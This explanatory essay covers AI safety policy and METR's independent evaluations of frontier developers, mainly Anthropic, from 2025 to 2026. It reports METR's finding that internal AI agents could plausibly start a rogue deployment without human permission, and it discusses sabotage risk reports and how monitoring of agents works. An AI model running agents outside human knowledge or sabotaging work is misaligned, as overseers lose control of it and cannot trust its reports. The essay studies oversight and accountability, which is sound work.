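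OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety rules. The resulting recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would have the state set minimum standards, require independent testing during training and before release, widen incident reporting, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. They also call for transparency about how far companies have automated AI research, the subject of METR's spending ratio. Newsom has signed bills to set up a system of independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, but the broader recommendations are not yet law.

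### Federal policy

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the Trump administration has tried to restrain state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California was still carrying out SB 53 in November 2026.

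The administration has relied on voluntary commitments from developers. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The accord is voluntary, so it is not illegal for a company to break its commitments.

### The case against heavier duties

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues for transparency laws over detailed safety rules. In the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than such rules can. A test required by law in 2025 might have been useless a year later. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also warn that governments that act too early could lock in policies that don't work, but they add that waiting could expose people to serious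 harm.

Other opponents have objected specifically to state regulation. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, neither of which SB 53 requires. They called the risks behind it "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that they didn't regret their opposition. Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate AI.

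The argument about changing technology is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. It is a much weaker reason to oppose wider incident reporting, which doesn't specify how a company must build or test its models and would give legislators the evidence they need to write better rules. The Office of Emergency Services has a more practical objection, that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers send a short notice during an emergency and a full report later, and combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports.

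## How much evidence has reached the public when developers worked with METR?

The laws in force mostly entitle the public to summaries. Anything more detailed has depended on what developers let METR see and publish. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR gained much deeper access and more freedom to publish its conclusions, but developers could still withhold the supporting evidence.

### Checking the companies' own reports

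In October 2025, METR published two reviews of companies' own risk assessments. One covered OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR gave OpenAI its input and later released a summary of it. The summary doesn't let readers follow the whole exchange, but outsiders could test the model themselves, as METR did, which they can't do with a model that a company hasn't released.

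The other review concerned Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without redactions, asked about the arguments, and received more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic and METR revised their documents several times as a result.

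Readers could weigh Anthropic's published argument against METR's criticism of it, but they had to rely on METR's account of anything Anthropic shared only in private. METR conceded that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, again working from an unredacted version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly.

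### A blank answer counted as a "no"

METR's next review, in May 2026, was less favourable. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey of how people used the model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material Anthropic supplied, which included the survey questions, details of the follow-up with participants, some results of monitoring for signs of faster research, and an internal review of the report. METR also had evidence from its March review, including five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of the sabotage report. With this material, METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

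A reader of the summary could not have caught this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company asks ten researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Nine say no and one leaves the question blank, but the company reports that all ten said no. The published figure looks plausible, and only someone with the individual answers can see that it is wrong. The error would matter in a group of ten, because the person who left the blank might have been the one most inclined to say yes.

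METR's other criticisms required less access. It thought the survey had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer surveys like this one accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. A careful outsider could have raised this objection from the public report alone.

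METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, namely METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is weak support, because a company could automate work internally without telling anyone.

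METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to rely on the original. Outsiders could therefore see what METR had objected to in the uncorrected report. If METR had published only the updated review, the corrected report would have looked sound from the start.

### Four companies in one report

Each of these reviews began with a document the developer had chosen to write. In February 2026, METR started a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the companies' internal use of AI over a fixed period instead of waiting for a model release.

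Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

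METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could have made such a deployment highly robust against attempts to stop it, but it expected this to change substantially within months. The public received a judgement about internal models across four competing companies that no single company could have supplied.

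The terms also let a company withdraw without METR announcing it, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company read an unflattering private report about itself and left.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned these redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. It said some interesting supporting details had been removed without notice in the text.

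METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It required relatively strong grounds to contest a redaction, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It still stood by its conclusions. A reader commented on the post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

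Of these choices, not comparing companies probably harms the public most. A government or customer deciding which company to trust would want to know which one monitors its agents best, and METR was one of the few organisations that could have told them.

### Employee-like access

METR had less freedom in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September (METR, 2026), than in the previous project. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR was given scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff, and ten business days of access to the model. The summary appeared in Anthropic's own system card, so readers could not be sure which wording was METR's.

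In October, METR made a general offer to work with developers to produce and share better evidence about loss of control with the public. The evidence would cover misaligned behaviour, safeguards against it, and the acceleration of research by AI. To study misaligned behaviour, METR would analyse a company's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse problems. This would go further than the GPT-5 checklist, which relied on OpenAI's answers about how it had trained the model.

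METR also published its approach to working with companies. Under its terms for the later Anthropic assessment, METR could tell readers whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers could then at least give less weight to those findings.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of employees, after a promise by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the White House accord. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

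Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. If METR reached that level of understanding, the gap between what it knows and what the public knows could grow, because METR would know more that it was not free to publish.

### The November 2026 assessment

These terms had their first major test on 5 November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR had asked the White House in March 2025 to consider collecting data on this from leading developers, and it now had far better evidence than a spending ratio. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving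 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's main measure combined results from many benchmarks into a single score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress on this measure is 1.9 times as fast. The estimates depended considerably on how METR made the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
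| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, research without AI's help would have reached about 1.2 times its earlier speed, instead of twice.

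Some of this evidence was new to the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out the claim that the underlying rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. He observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could still make that claim. These scores therefore support METR's case for disclosing what internal models can do.

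METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

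The missing evidence mattered most for predicting Anthropic's future progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back that progress. If that is right, the acceleration could compound. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers who doubt the finding can't check it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

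METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but said the speedup had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

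The public statement may have been literally true, but it concealed how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Should evaluators publish their evidence or only their verdict?

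Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She writes for herself, not for METR, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She starts from the premise that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor can check a company's accounts against accepted rules, but AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove in the same way. She therefore thinks outside investigators should work like scientists, finding evidence and letting others interpret it.

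Cotra expects publication to help in three ways. Companies would learn which safety methods work for their competitors, details that social and legal obstacles make hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from fast progress, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Other experts could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which would make it harder for companies to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

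Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on methods but not its prompts or code. Readers would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but she wanted them to be able to form their own view of the difficult judgements. The November assessment fell well short of that standard.

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same reason but admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In October, the company had given another reason, that some safety information could help malicious actors.

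The first of Cotra's benefits is a reason against publishing here. Publishing a good method for monitoring agents makes rivals that copy it safer, but publishing how AI has sped up a company's research helps rivals speed up their own, which METR and Anthropic both worry about. Anthropic therefore has a better case for redacting the November assessment than for redacting evidence about safeguards. However, the same redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

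Sharing the evidence confidentially with a public body would avoid much of this problem. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

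Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. His argument is stronger unless Anthropic can show that the committee couldn't keep the material secret, which White didn't claim in the letter.

### Does METR have enough independence and authority?

Publishing less evidence makes the evaluator's independence more important. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can remove METR at any time.

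Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts tokens from developers, and these are worth money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof the money was meant for METR from the start. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

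METR has answered some of this indirectly. It disclosed the social ties and shared offices itself, and its published findings count against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. METR reported the miscounted survey answer, called the evidence in the February report inadequate, and said that Anthropic understated the acceleration in its public August report.

METR describes its own authority much as Gyges does. In May, it wrote that its pilot with the four companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR can tell the public that a company has hidden something important, which may embarrass the company, but it cannot force the company to disclose the information.

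An independent evaluator with full access might still not produce results that others can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection in its title and discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

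For the November assessment, METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models, and it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data. Another team could not repeat the analysis without the redacted figures.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR had asked in May for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to evaluators and the public.
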